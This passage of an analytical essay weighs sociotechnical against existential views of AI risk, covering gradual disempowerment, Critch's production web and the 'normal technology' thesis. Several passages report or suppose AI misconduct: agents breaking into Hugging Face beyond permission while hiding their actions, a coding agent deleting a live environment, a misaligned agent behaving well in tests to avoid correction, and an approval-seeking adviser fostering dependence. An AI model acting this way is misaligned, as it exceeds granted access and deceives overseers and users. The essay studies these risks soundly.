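Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Researchers can seldom tell someone's real values from a transcript, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, the AI might confirm a delusion, pass judgment on a user's partner, or write a breakup message that the user sends word for word. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations,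 and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
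| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. They regard the rates of actual harm as a lower bound, because people who regret following the AI's advice may never return to say so.

The severe rates could also be too high. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but by that measure a "moderate" rating and a "severe" rating count as agreement. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076 percent.

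In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause, and the kinds of users who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They also rated conversations highly when they had apparently adopted a false belief, but gave low ratings when they had acted against their values, probably because many already regretted it. A company that trained its AI purely to please users might therefore encourage some of these harms.

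This provides little evidence about whether people are losing control of institutions. Sharma and colleagues note that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without individual disempowerment. A laid-off accountant may have accurate beliefs and act on her own values but still have no influence over the company that replaced her. Conversely, an official who relies too much on Claude does little damage to her department if her colleagues check her work.

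The study's measure may even be low in fields where people are losing influence. Software development had one of the lowest rates and made up about 40 percent of use, but programming is work that AI could plausibly take over early. Programmers who delegate it willingly and get good results would hardly register in the study, yet they could be making their own profession unnecessary. To test the claims about institutions, researchers would need to measure who makes an organization's decisions and whether anyone can reverse them.

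### Whether AI advisers would warn people in time

An obvious reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would have very capable AI advisers. 80,000 Hours lists this objection first: if humanity avoids the other risks from AI, advanced AI will help it deal with this one. An adviser that served a voter's interests would tell her that a proposed law would reduce her influence in 20 years, and explain what to do about it. Earlier societies gradually got into trouble without this kind of help.

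The objection is strong against versions of the argument in which people fail to notice what is happening, but weaker where they notice and still have reasons to continue. Suppose that each of ten companies gains 3 units by handing its decisions to AI, and that each handover costs every company 1 unit, perhaps because their customers lose income. A company that hands over its decisions comes out 2 units ahead, whatever the others do. But if all ten do so, each gains 3 units and loses 10, leaving it 7 units worse off. An honest adviser would warn its company about this but would still have to admit that handing over its decisions was the best move the company could make alone.

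The companies need an enforceable agreement, and AI might also help with that by finding terms everyone accepts and checking that everyone complies. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that can represent people's interests and keep up with the competition. So AI advice could help a lot if people use it to negotiate with one another while they still have bargaining power.

What the advisers learn to do also matters. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) shows in a formal model that an adviser rewarded for its user's approval can gain by making the user more reliant on it, if the relationship lasts long enough. Such an adviser would have little reason to recommend independence. But it would not be fully serving its user, so the result is an objection to a common way of training advisers rather than to the idea that good ones would help.

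### Ownership, taxation and law

If people own the AI companies, they could live on profits instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people wealthy but doubt that it would preserve their influence. They cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

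The aristocrats, however, lost power to other people, who could legally own factories. AI systems would need some comparable way to hold wealth. Suppose AI-run enterprises that nobody effectively controls own 1 percent of all capital, reinvest everything and grow by 20 percent a year. People own the other 99 percent and spend half of their returns, so their capital grows by only 10 percent a year. The AI-run enterprises would overtake them after about 53 years, by which time people would be more than 150 times richer than at the start.

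That would be relative disempowerment without poverty, and it depends on AI systems holding an initial 1 percent of capital. If the law kept all capital under the real control of human owners, there would be no separate AI share to grow. Kulveit and colleagues propose restrictions on AI ownership, among other measures. To keep human control real, such a law would have to cover companies that people own on paper but whose owners never overrule the AI. That rule would be much harder to define than a ban on AI shareholders.

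Kulveit and colleagues also propose taxing AI revenues progressively to redistribute money and subsidize human participation in important sectors. Subsidizing participation partly addresses their worry about dependence on the state, because the recipients would still be doing work that somebody needs. Giving citizens shares that the government cannot easily take back might also help, although a government that no longer needed its citizens could change property law.

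Kulveit and colleagues would also have the law require human oversight of critical decisions. Cigna's reported handling of flagged claims suggests that companies can comply with such rules without meaningful oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to look for ways around any rule that sacrifices a lot of value. They also worry that countries with strict rules would fall behind countries without them, so they regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps that need international cooperation.

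*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a simulation in which institutions lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions and governments reserve some attention for less visible problems. These figures come from a model Sahoo designed, not from measurements of real institutions, so they are not a forecast. His suggested remedies are more useful than the figures. He proposes protecting the budgets of institutions that work on long-term risks, and reserving some important decisions for human deliberation, even when this is slower, so that people keep the ability to govern.

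A stopgap could be enough if people used the time well. Ten extra years in which workers and voters still have bargaining power might be long enough to negotiate a treaty or spread ownership more widely.

### Jedlička's critique

In a more fundamental reply, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance. The only feedback in their accounts makes matters worse. He calls this technological determinism, which treats technology as a force that develops by its own logic while society adapts to it.

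Jedlička thinks these accounts leave out how people interpret events. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, the response to AI will depend on what people believe about it. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may demand restrictions even if bad management was the real cause.

People also organize against technology that threatens their work. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines during the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and wealth depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. Personal relationships with AI could draw people to both sides, because some people become attached to a machine that seems to care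 for them, while others resent and resist anything that limits their freedom.

Institutions also vary from place to place, and their early choices can be hard to reverse, as when a British law of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, and Jedlička expects them to keep diverging. If he is right, disempowerment is unlikely to take the same form everywhere, which counts against the prediction that it would be global.

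He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectation of very powerful AI becomes strong enough to redirect AI development. This could happen before anyone builds such a system. A widely believed prediction of disempowerment might then prove false because people would act to prevent the disempowerment.

Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and he warns that humanity may not escape future technological traps just because it escaped earlier ones. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. He describes his framework as a way to widen the range of futures people consider, not as a complete predictive model.

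Jedlička's charge that the feedback only makes matters worse is not entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They discuss regulation, redistribution and protest at length, but argue that each may backfire or lose its force, and that competitors will eventually displace those who resist. Jedlička makes a better point about the timing of revolts, which Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance to suppress. People may revolt well before a government has such surveillance, while it still needs human police.

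The historical examples support his case less than he suggests. The Luddites and the Swing rioters fought when employers still needed large numbers of workers, and he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. When later labour movements won lasting gains, they did so partly because they could stop work. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that leverage, so a history of successful resistance is consistent with their account as well as his.

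### Resistance so far

By 2026, some members of the public were already resisting AI. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage models by contaminating their training data. He considers the protests too small to halt the spread of AI but thinks they could grow, partly because many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organize than earlier workers were.

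The most relevant case among employees is the 2023 strike by Hollywood's screenwriters, which was partly over AI and won limits on how studios could use it. The writers were defending human participation itself, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. The strike worked because the studios could not make enough new shows without writers. It is good evidence that people will resist replacement and can win, but only while someone still needs their work.

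Corrective feedback also came from inside the industry in 2026. OpenAI's training pauses and shelved release show that a leading company can slow down despite competition, but they followed a break-in that everyone could recognize as harmful. A company that replaces its middle managers with a better and cheaper system may please its customers and never have such an incident.

California's law on health insurers requires a human decision, while Britain's new data law permits more automation. Legislators have mostly protected a person's right to have a human involved in a decision about them, which is a narrower aim than keeping the economy or the state dependent on people.

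This record shows that people do not passively accept whatever happens, but not that their resistance is strong enough to change the overall direction. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that could help settle whether it is, such as labour's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. If Jedlička is right about corrective feedback, the shift towards AI should slow or reverse in the countries and industries where people resist most. If those places instead lose business to less restrictive rivals and then relax their rules, that would support Kulveit and colleagues.

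## Why many sociotechnical critics stop short of existential conclusions

Both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. build their arguments from harms that sociotechnical critics have documented for years, such as biased models, surveillance and officials who defer to software. Many of those critics still refuse to conclude that such harms could destroy humanity's prospects. They give five main reasons, some about how likely a catastrophe is and others about whether people should discuss these harms in existential terms.

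### Close study and long extrapolation

Sociotechnical researchers usually study one system in one setting, because the same software can behave very differently elsewhere. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool that the health software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody would know when a prediction was still useful. If a result doesn't carry over from a company's tests to a hospital ward, there is little reason to trust an extrapolation from today's AI to the fate of humanity.

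Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, as insurers have for car accidents, or a precise model, as poker players have for a deck of cards. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, so the published figures are personal judgments, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. According to Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that AI will destroy humanity before the decade is out. If another forecaster said one in 10,000, averaging that with one in ten would give about 5 percent, nearly all of it from the higher guess.

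Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives related advice, based on its writers' experience with predictions of environmental collapse. It recommends examining the actual pathway to the catastrophe and the assumptions behind a person's "p(doom)", which is slang for their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

But if nobody can estimate the probability, nobody can justify calling it low. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Astronomers responded by taking more measurements, which is a good precedent for studying a speculative risk.

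Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments don't need a probability estimate if they choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever assumptions prove correct. This works for measures like early-warning systems and whistleblower protections, but not for every choice. They accept that releasing powerful models openly would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Anyone deciding whether to allow such releases has to judge, at least roughly, which of those futures is more likely.

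### Whether institutions will adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in control. They argue that a new AI capability affects society only after companies build products with it, people change their habits and organizations rearrange their work. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign them. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but that use took up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. These delays give people time to correct mistakes through audits, liability rules, trading halts and limits on what software may access.

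In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their recommended focus on inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and democratic decline roughly matches Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. They point out that her account relies heavily on attackers, whereas their concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism". They describe such risks as extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

They give no separate argument for "unlikely" and base the judgment on their general expectation that institutions will adapt. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that they should have been clearer about the role of resilience in dealing with both diffuse harms and potential catastrophes.

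Their best evidence comes from industries where people can easily trace harm to its source. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo, which was cautious, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, reports that by June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

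The essay itself gives social media as a counterexample. Competition pushed companies towards feeds that relied more on recommendations, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is very hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. The causes of harm from gradual disempowerment would be similarly hard to prove, and far harder than the cause of an injury in a car crash. So the evidence for adaptation is weakest for the kind of harm Kulveit and colleagues describe.

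Adaptation also takes money and effort. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government's investment in resilience has been underwhelming. Legislators, agencies, hospitals and power companies would all have to act, in a political system that offers many ways to block them. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that attackers can use a new capability without waiting for slow-moving organizations to adopt it.

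These critics reply that restricting access to powerful models would be worse. Similar models would be widely available within a few months, they argue, and keeping access restricted for longer would require increasingly severe controls. They may be right, but this only shows that institutions should adapt, and the claim that catastrophe is unlikely depends on institutions actually adapting.

### Attention, money and the interests of large firms

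In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had co-written a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots" because they string words together without understanding them. In a public response to the letter, they said that its talk of powerful future minds distracted people from harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

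Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the political argument in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that people who promise utopia from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and people who warn that it could kill everyone often share the same ideas, and that both help make building it seem inevitable. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can test such systems for safety.

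Critics who make this argument assume that existential talk takes attention away from present harms and that the policies it encourages favour large firms. Narayanan and Kapoor give some support to the second assumption. If governments license AI developers and ban the open release of models, fewer companies can compete and more applications depend on the same few models. A flaw in one model could then affect every application that depends on it, so a policy meant to prevent catastrophe would increase the risk of common-cause failure.

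Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits, and measured their concerns. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

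The experiments averaged 3,600 participants each, enough to detect a substantial distraction effect. For example, a comparison between two groups of 900 would usually detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation. So the simplest version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes the public care less about discrimination or misinformation, is probably false.

However, a few headlines cannot reproduce years of news coverage. More importantly, a person can worry about two problems at once, but a foundation cannot spend the same million dollars on both, and a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings. Hoes and Gilardi studied public opinion, so their results cannot show whether existential talk has redirected research grants or helped companies lobby for favourable rules. To find out, researchers would have to compare grants, hearings and bills before and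 after existential risk became prominent.

American politics in 2026 makes the claim about large firms harder to assess. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down and for a rule requiring every company to admit outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with his call to slow down. According to the Hindustan Times, President Trump called the industry's warnings a "hoax" and said new rules would let China race ahead. If the companies hoped that talk of catastrophe would win them convenient regulation, they had not persuaded the White House. They may still have hoped for it, and compulsory evaluation could burden small rivals more than large firms. But the warnings could be true even if they benefit the companies that give them.

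### Who is responsible

The "stochastic parrots" statement also said that the harms of AI come from the people and companies that deploy it. Critics worry that describing a machine as an agent gives them an excuse. The issue became prominent after July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Many commentators said the agents had "gone rogue", which Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues.

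The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* shows what such language can leave out. It argues that OpenAI ran so many capable agents in an environment that could not contain them because AI companies raised enormous sums by promising AGI, so a company that slows down looks imprudent to investors and fears losing to a rival. OpenAI also controlled the monitoring and took about two months to get a full picture of what had happened.

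This is a better explanation than "rogue", but accepting it doesn't require denying that the agents pursued an aim. The law often holds people responsible for things that act on their own. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite whatever the dog wanted, and an employer may be liable for an employee's mistake. Denying a machine's agency can also protect the company that made it. After the Kiro outage, for example, Amazon blamed user error.

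Critics can reply that newspapers shape public opinion long before a court assigns liability. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by describing one incident in two ways and asking readers whom they blame. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) propose a sensible interim position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, but also say that nobody has yet solved the problem of controlling increasingly capable agents.

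### The ranking implied by "existential"

The remaining reason concerns the word "existential" itself. By the usual definition, Hinton was right that Gebru's concerns are not existentially serious, since discrimination does not threaten all of humanity. But he also sounds as if he ranks a possible loss for everyone above actual ruin for some. The philosopher Kyle Whyte raises a related problem about climate change in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), where he observes that some Indigenous peoples already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. People who think of the apocalypse as a future event can easily overlook those who have already lived through one.

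Some forms of longtermism make the ranking explicit. If the future could contain ten million billion people, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would count as much as saving ten million people today. Hardly any present harm could outweigh that, even though nobody can measure such a small change in risk.

But the ranking doesn't follow from the definition. "Existential catastrophe" describes a loss by its scope and permanence, and someone can use the term while giving priority to people who are suffering now. Concern about extinction also doesn't require counting future people, since extinction would kill everyone alive, including the people current systems treat worst. Critics can fairly answer that in practice the label often attracts funding and prestige. That is a good reason to argue openly about priorities, but a weaker reason to give up a useful distinction.

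### Thinking a catastrophe improbable and declining to discuss it

Only one of the five reasons, resilience, directly supports the belief that an existential catastrophe is improbable. The argument from method supports withholding judgment. The arguments about politics, responsibility and the word "existential" concern the effects of talking about catastrophe, and they could be correct even if the risk were 30 percent.

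People also combine these views in different ways. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan includes existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and is glad that people study them, though he expects AI's effects to take decades. Gebru and Torres consider attempts to build AGI unsafe but reject the existential framing. Archer and Suhendra (2026) add in the subtitle of *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that AIs still pose risks.

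Sociotechnical critics know a great deal about how institutions fail. If Kasirzadeh or Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right, these critics are among the people best able to notice, but refusing to discuss the possibility of existential catastrophe makes them less likely to do so.

### What limits the damage

A critic can decline to discuss extinction without explaining why it won't happen, but one who accepts Perrow's premises and also calls catastrophe improbable needs to explain why. Those premises imply that complex, tightly coupled systems will keep having serious accidents, and they set no upper limit on the damage.

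A simple model shows what such an account has to establish. Suppose each system that fails brings down m others on average. As long as m is below 1, a single failure disables an average of

1 / (1 − m)

systems in total, including the first. If m is 0.5, that is two systems. If m is 0.9, it is ten, and at 0.99 it is 100. Once m exceeds 1, a failure can keep spreading until there are no more systems within reach. The critic therefore has to explain why m will stay below 1 for the systems people need to survive.

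Part of the reason is that most systems are only loosely connected, as Perrow observed, and what happened in the year 2000 supports this. Another reason is that today's agents can do far more than they can do reliably, a gap that Skorburg argues protects against a sudden AI takeover. The gap plausibly limits cascades too, because people who expect errors tend to keep checks in place. But Skorburg does not expect it to last. He is more worried about how people will reorganize their work around AI as the gap closes. That reorganization could remove the checks and raise m.

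Part of the best answer is that people would probably see the danger growing. If m rose gradually from 0.5 to 0.9, the average failure would become five times as large, and the larger failures would give people a reason to loosen the connections. Regulators did this after the Flash Crash, and CrowdStrike did it after its outage. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about the July break-in, which they think supports their "continuity hypothesis". The agents' behaviour became widely known while they were still bad at hiding what they did and far from causing serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce.

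This is a good reply to the claim that accidents alone will destroy civilization, especially because a cascade would also have to do irreversible damage. It is less convincing if people grow used to the warnings, as NASA did, or if m jumps because thousands of organizations adopt the same model within months. It does not apply to gradual disempowerment, which may produce no failures. To answer that concern, critics would have to rely on something like the organized resistance that Jedlička expects.

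### Forecasts that the evidence of 2026 has overtaken

The case for adaptation also depends on forecasts about what AI can do and how companies will behave, several of which have held up poorly. The 2025 essay argued that a system prone to dangerous misreadings of its instructions would fail in low-stakes settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions. At Hugging Face, the harm happened during testing. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

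| Forecast by Narayanan and Kapoor | Position by late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Companies will take basic precautions to control their AI | Overtaken, as they accept |
| AI tools for finding security flaws will tend to favour defenders | Uncertain; they now think attackers could gain the advantage |
| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections | In serious doubt |
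| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | Hard to defend for persuasion in general, less clear for costly actions |
| The economic effects of AI will take decades | Too early to judge |

The Hindustan Times reported in a September 2026 headline that AI "now beats some of the best human forecasters". The test in the essay was harder, since it required beating a trained team with its own software, but the remaining gap looks small.

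In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4, when it had some personal information about its opponent, was more persuasive in about 64 percent of the debates where one side did better. Those participants gave up nothing by changing their minds. The essay set a stricter standard, under which even giving a £20 bonus to charity was not good evidence that AI could talk people into something dangerous. This standard makes the forecast harder to refute but also less reassuring, since someone who persuades voters or officials rarely needs them to knowingly act against their own interests.

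The most important forecast concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with less and less human help. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to it, and acknowledged that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs, a possibility he takes seriously but does not worry much about.

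By September 2026 Amodei was saying that such a loop had started inside Anthropic, though this is a company's description of its own work. AI as Normal Technology's *at a glance* page lists an August essay by Narayanan and Kapoor arguing that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. "Nowhere close" still looks too strong. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even self-improving AI would face limits outside its own design, such as laws, slow experiments and organizations that resist change. Those limits might well delay the economic effects, but they would do less to preserve the time institutions need to adapt between a small warning and a large failure.

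## Whether agents and sociotechnical systems are rival explanations

Much of the argument between the two camps is about whether to blame a catastrophe on machines with bad goals or on failing institutions. Writers often treat this as a choice, but "what caused it?" can mean at least three things: what acted, what explains the harm, or what people should change.

### What acts, what explains the harm and what to change

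In the Kiro outage at Amazon, a coding agent deleted a live environment. The cause is disputed and could have been the agent's objectives, its poor judgment or the permissions that engineers gave it. It is easier to settle what to change, because requiring a second person to approve such deletions would have helped whichever explanation is correct.

Someone who says "the AI did it" and someone who replies "no, management did" can both be right, because they are often answering different questions without noticing. The first is describing what acted, and the second is usually explaining why it happened.

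To work out where to intervene, Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI risks by their main cause: people who misuse AI, AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, or the interaction of AI with larger social systems. This is a sensible start, but the main cause is not always the best place to intervene. Drivers' mistakes cause many road deaths, yet crash barriers may save more lives than more driver training. They also accept that many risks combine several causes, and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category.

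When a harm requires two causes, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of it is due to each. For example, if an AI agent attempts something harmful in 10 percent of deployments, and safeguards fail to stop 10 percent of those attempts, harm occurs in 1 percent of deployments. Perfect alignment would prevent all of that harm, but so would perfect safeguards.

Halving either the rate of harmful actions by the agent or the rate of safeguard failures halves the harm, so it makes sense to ask which is cheaper to reduce. If halving the safeguard failures costs a fifth as much, a company should start there, even though the agent is what takes the harmful action.

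Explaining a catastrophe through either machines or institutions can also leave out individual people. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. On this view, people make choices both when they invent a technology and when they adopt it. An executive who approves a dangerous release has made a decision, regardless of the machine's goals or the strength of the competition.

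### Organizations as agents

Treating the two explanations as rivals also assumes that institutions are not agents. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit reject this assumption in *Group Agency* (2011). They count something as an agent if it acts on beliefs and goals, or on states that work like them. A company can meet this definition, and its views can differ from those of its members.

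To see how, imagine a board that will release an AI model only if the tests were adequate and the safeguards are ready.

| | Were the tests adequate? | Are the safeguards ready? | Release the model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent, so the board needs another rule to act coherently. If it votes on each of the two conditions and accepts the conclusion that follows from the results, it will release a model that two of its three directors think it should withhold.

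If List and Pettit are right, a company that pursues profit at the public's expense can itself be an agent with misaligned goals. In a 2021 paper, List treats organizations and AI systems as two kinds of non-human agent that raise similar problems for regulators.

If companies count as group agents, the agent and sociotechnical accounts overlap, but they remain distinct. A company has procedures for forming a view and acting on it, but a market or an arms race does not. Many sociotechnical mechanisms work between organizations, where no group agent is in charge.

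### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story about a "production web", in which technology companies sell software that can manage a business. Firms that let the software make more of their decisions outcompete others, which then have to do the same. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and property begin to trade with one another, until as a group they need nothing from anyone else.

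These companies supply people with many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. Their own boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on them too heavily to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

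Critch then changes who does what, but each version ends the same way. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports from them. But some countries offer looser rules to attract business, and stricter countries either relax their own or lose influence.

He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it tends to continue when someone interferes with one part, and agent-agnostic because it does not matter much who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people can lead, and a member who gets distracted will catch up. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

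Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, argues that roles such as producer and consumer explain these outcomes better than particular agents do. An analyst should therefore ask whether the market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators before asking what any one firm will do.

Critch offers two descriptions of how the story ends. In one, many agents together destroyed humanity, although none was the main cause. In the other, competitive pressure excluded people from controlling the world and eventually from existing. He thinks these descriptions are compatible, just as chemical and biological descriptions of the human body are. But they suggest different remedies. One is to give every agent a strong preference against marginalizing people, and another is to reduce the competition. Critch considers both valuable and arguably necessary.

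He is right that the two descriptions are compatible. But the story does not show that a production web could arise if every AI system did what its owners wanted. The companies' real objectives are opaque sets of numbers, which developers tuned to produce good business results. The directors presumably want to stay alive, so an AI manager that pleases its board with each decision while leading it towards extinction is not doing what the board wants, and the story is partly about misalignment.

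Critch's best defence is the collective-action problem that also limits what honest AI advisers can achieve. If no director wants to stop alone, an AI manager could serve its board faithfully and still help cause the disaster.

It is also unclear how much competition would disadvantage a company that looked after people. Suppose one company reinvests all its profits, while a rival with the same rate of return spends 5 percent of its profits on human needs and reinvests the rest. By the time the first company has grown a thousandfold, its rival has grown about 700-fold and is still very large. For competition to eliminate companies like the rival, either caring for people must cost much more than this, or ruthless companies must be able to use a modest lead to gain control.

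### Kasirzadeh's attempt to unite the two camps

Kasirzadeh argues that if discrimination, manipulation and surveillance can compound into an existential catastrophe, then it is "epistemically unsound" to treat social and existential risks as separate subjects. She also thinks the separation is dangerous, because researchers and regulators use different frameworks for ethical, catastrophic and existential risks, and harms could build up unnoticed in the gaps between them.

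She traces the split partly to the kinds of AI each side studied. People worried about existential risk focused on agents that learn by acting in an environment, while those worried about ethics studied a wider range of systems. Many prominent writers on existential risk also held views such as longtermism, which some ethics researchers found objectionable or irrelevant. Neither reason shows that the harms are unrelated.

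Each camp can also use methods developed in the other. Kasirzadeh gives the example of interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs. It developed in response to social risks such as bias, and researchers now use a version of it to look inside models for existential dangers.

Kasirzadeh's argument gives the camps a shared subject, but she says that the decisive and accumulative pathways work through "fundamentally different causal mechanisms". Her argument also depends on the accumulative hypothesis. If social harms do not compound to the point of societal collapse, a researcher who studies biased hiring software is working on a serious problem but not on an early stage of an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications.

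### Access, capability and warning signs

Another argument for combining the two explanations is that an AI agent needs access to do harm. Sienicki and Sienicki list access separately from capability because even a brilliant system can do little without accounts, money or equipment. People and institutions decide whether to grant that access, so every agentic catastrophe seems to begin with an institutional decision.

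Agents initially depend on institutions for access, but this argument weakens as agents become more capable. OpenAI gave its agents computers and a task, but nobody gave them permission to enter Hugging Face's systems. An agent that can take the access it needs depends less on what institutions grant.

Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that misalignment, misuse, organizational failure and competition need not have the same causes or require the same safeguards. The paperclip maximizer and the production web both end in human extinction, but preventing them may require different measures, just as two diseases that both end in heart failure may require different treatments.

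The two kinds of catastrophe should look different beforehand. A misaligned agent that can plan might behave well during tests because it expects people to correct it or shut it down otherwise. Good test results would then become less reassuring as the agent became more capable. A drifting institution usually has no plan to deceive anyone, so better measurement is more likely to reveal the problem. There are exceptions, such as Robodebt, where officials misled the Ombudsman about the scheme.

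The two camps also disagree about what AI will be able to do, but sociotechnical writers disagree about this among themselves too. Kulveit and colleagues blame institutions and incentives, but they assume that AI will be able to outcompete people in almost every role, which puts them closer to Bostrom on capability than to many sociotechnical critics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain a normal technology for much longer, so they could accept everything Kulveit and colleagues say about incentives and still reject their conclusion.

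### Remedies that compete or conflict

Aligning each AI system with its operator would not prevent gradual disempowerment, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that it would also leave a catastrophic risk of misuse. If a few people had a monopoly on artificial general intelligence that reliably pursued their goals, they could have far more power than any existing technology provides. Technical success in preventing AI from disobeying its owners could therefore expose humanity to misuse by those owners.

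That danger depends on who controls the technology, so it is a good reason to work on institutions before the technical problem is solved, but not an argument against also working on alignment.

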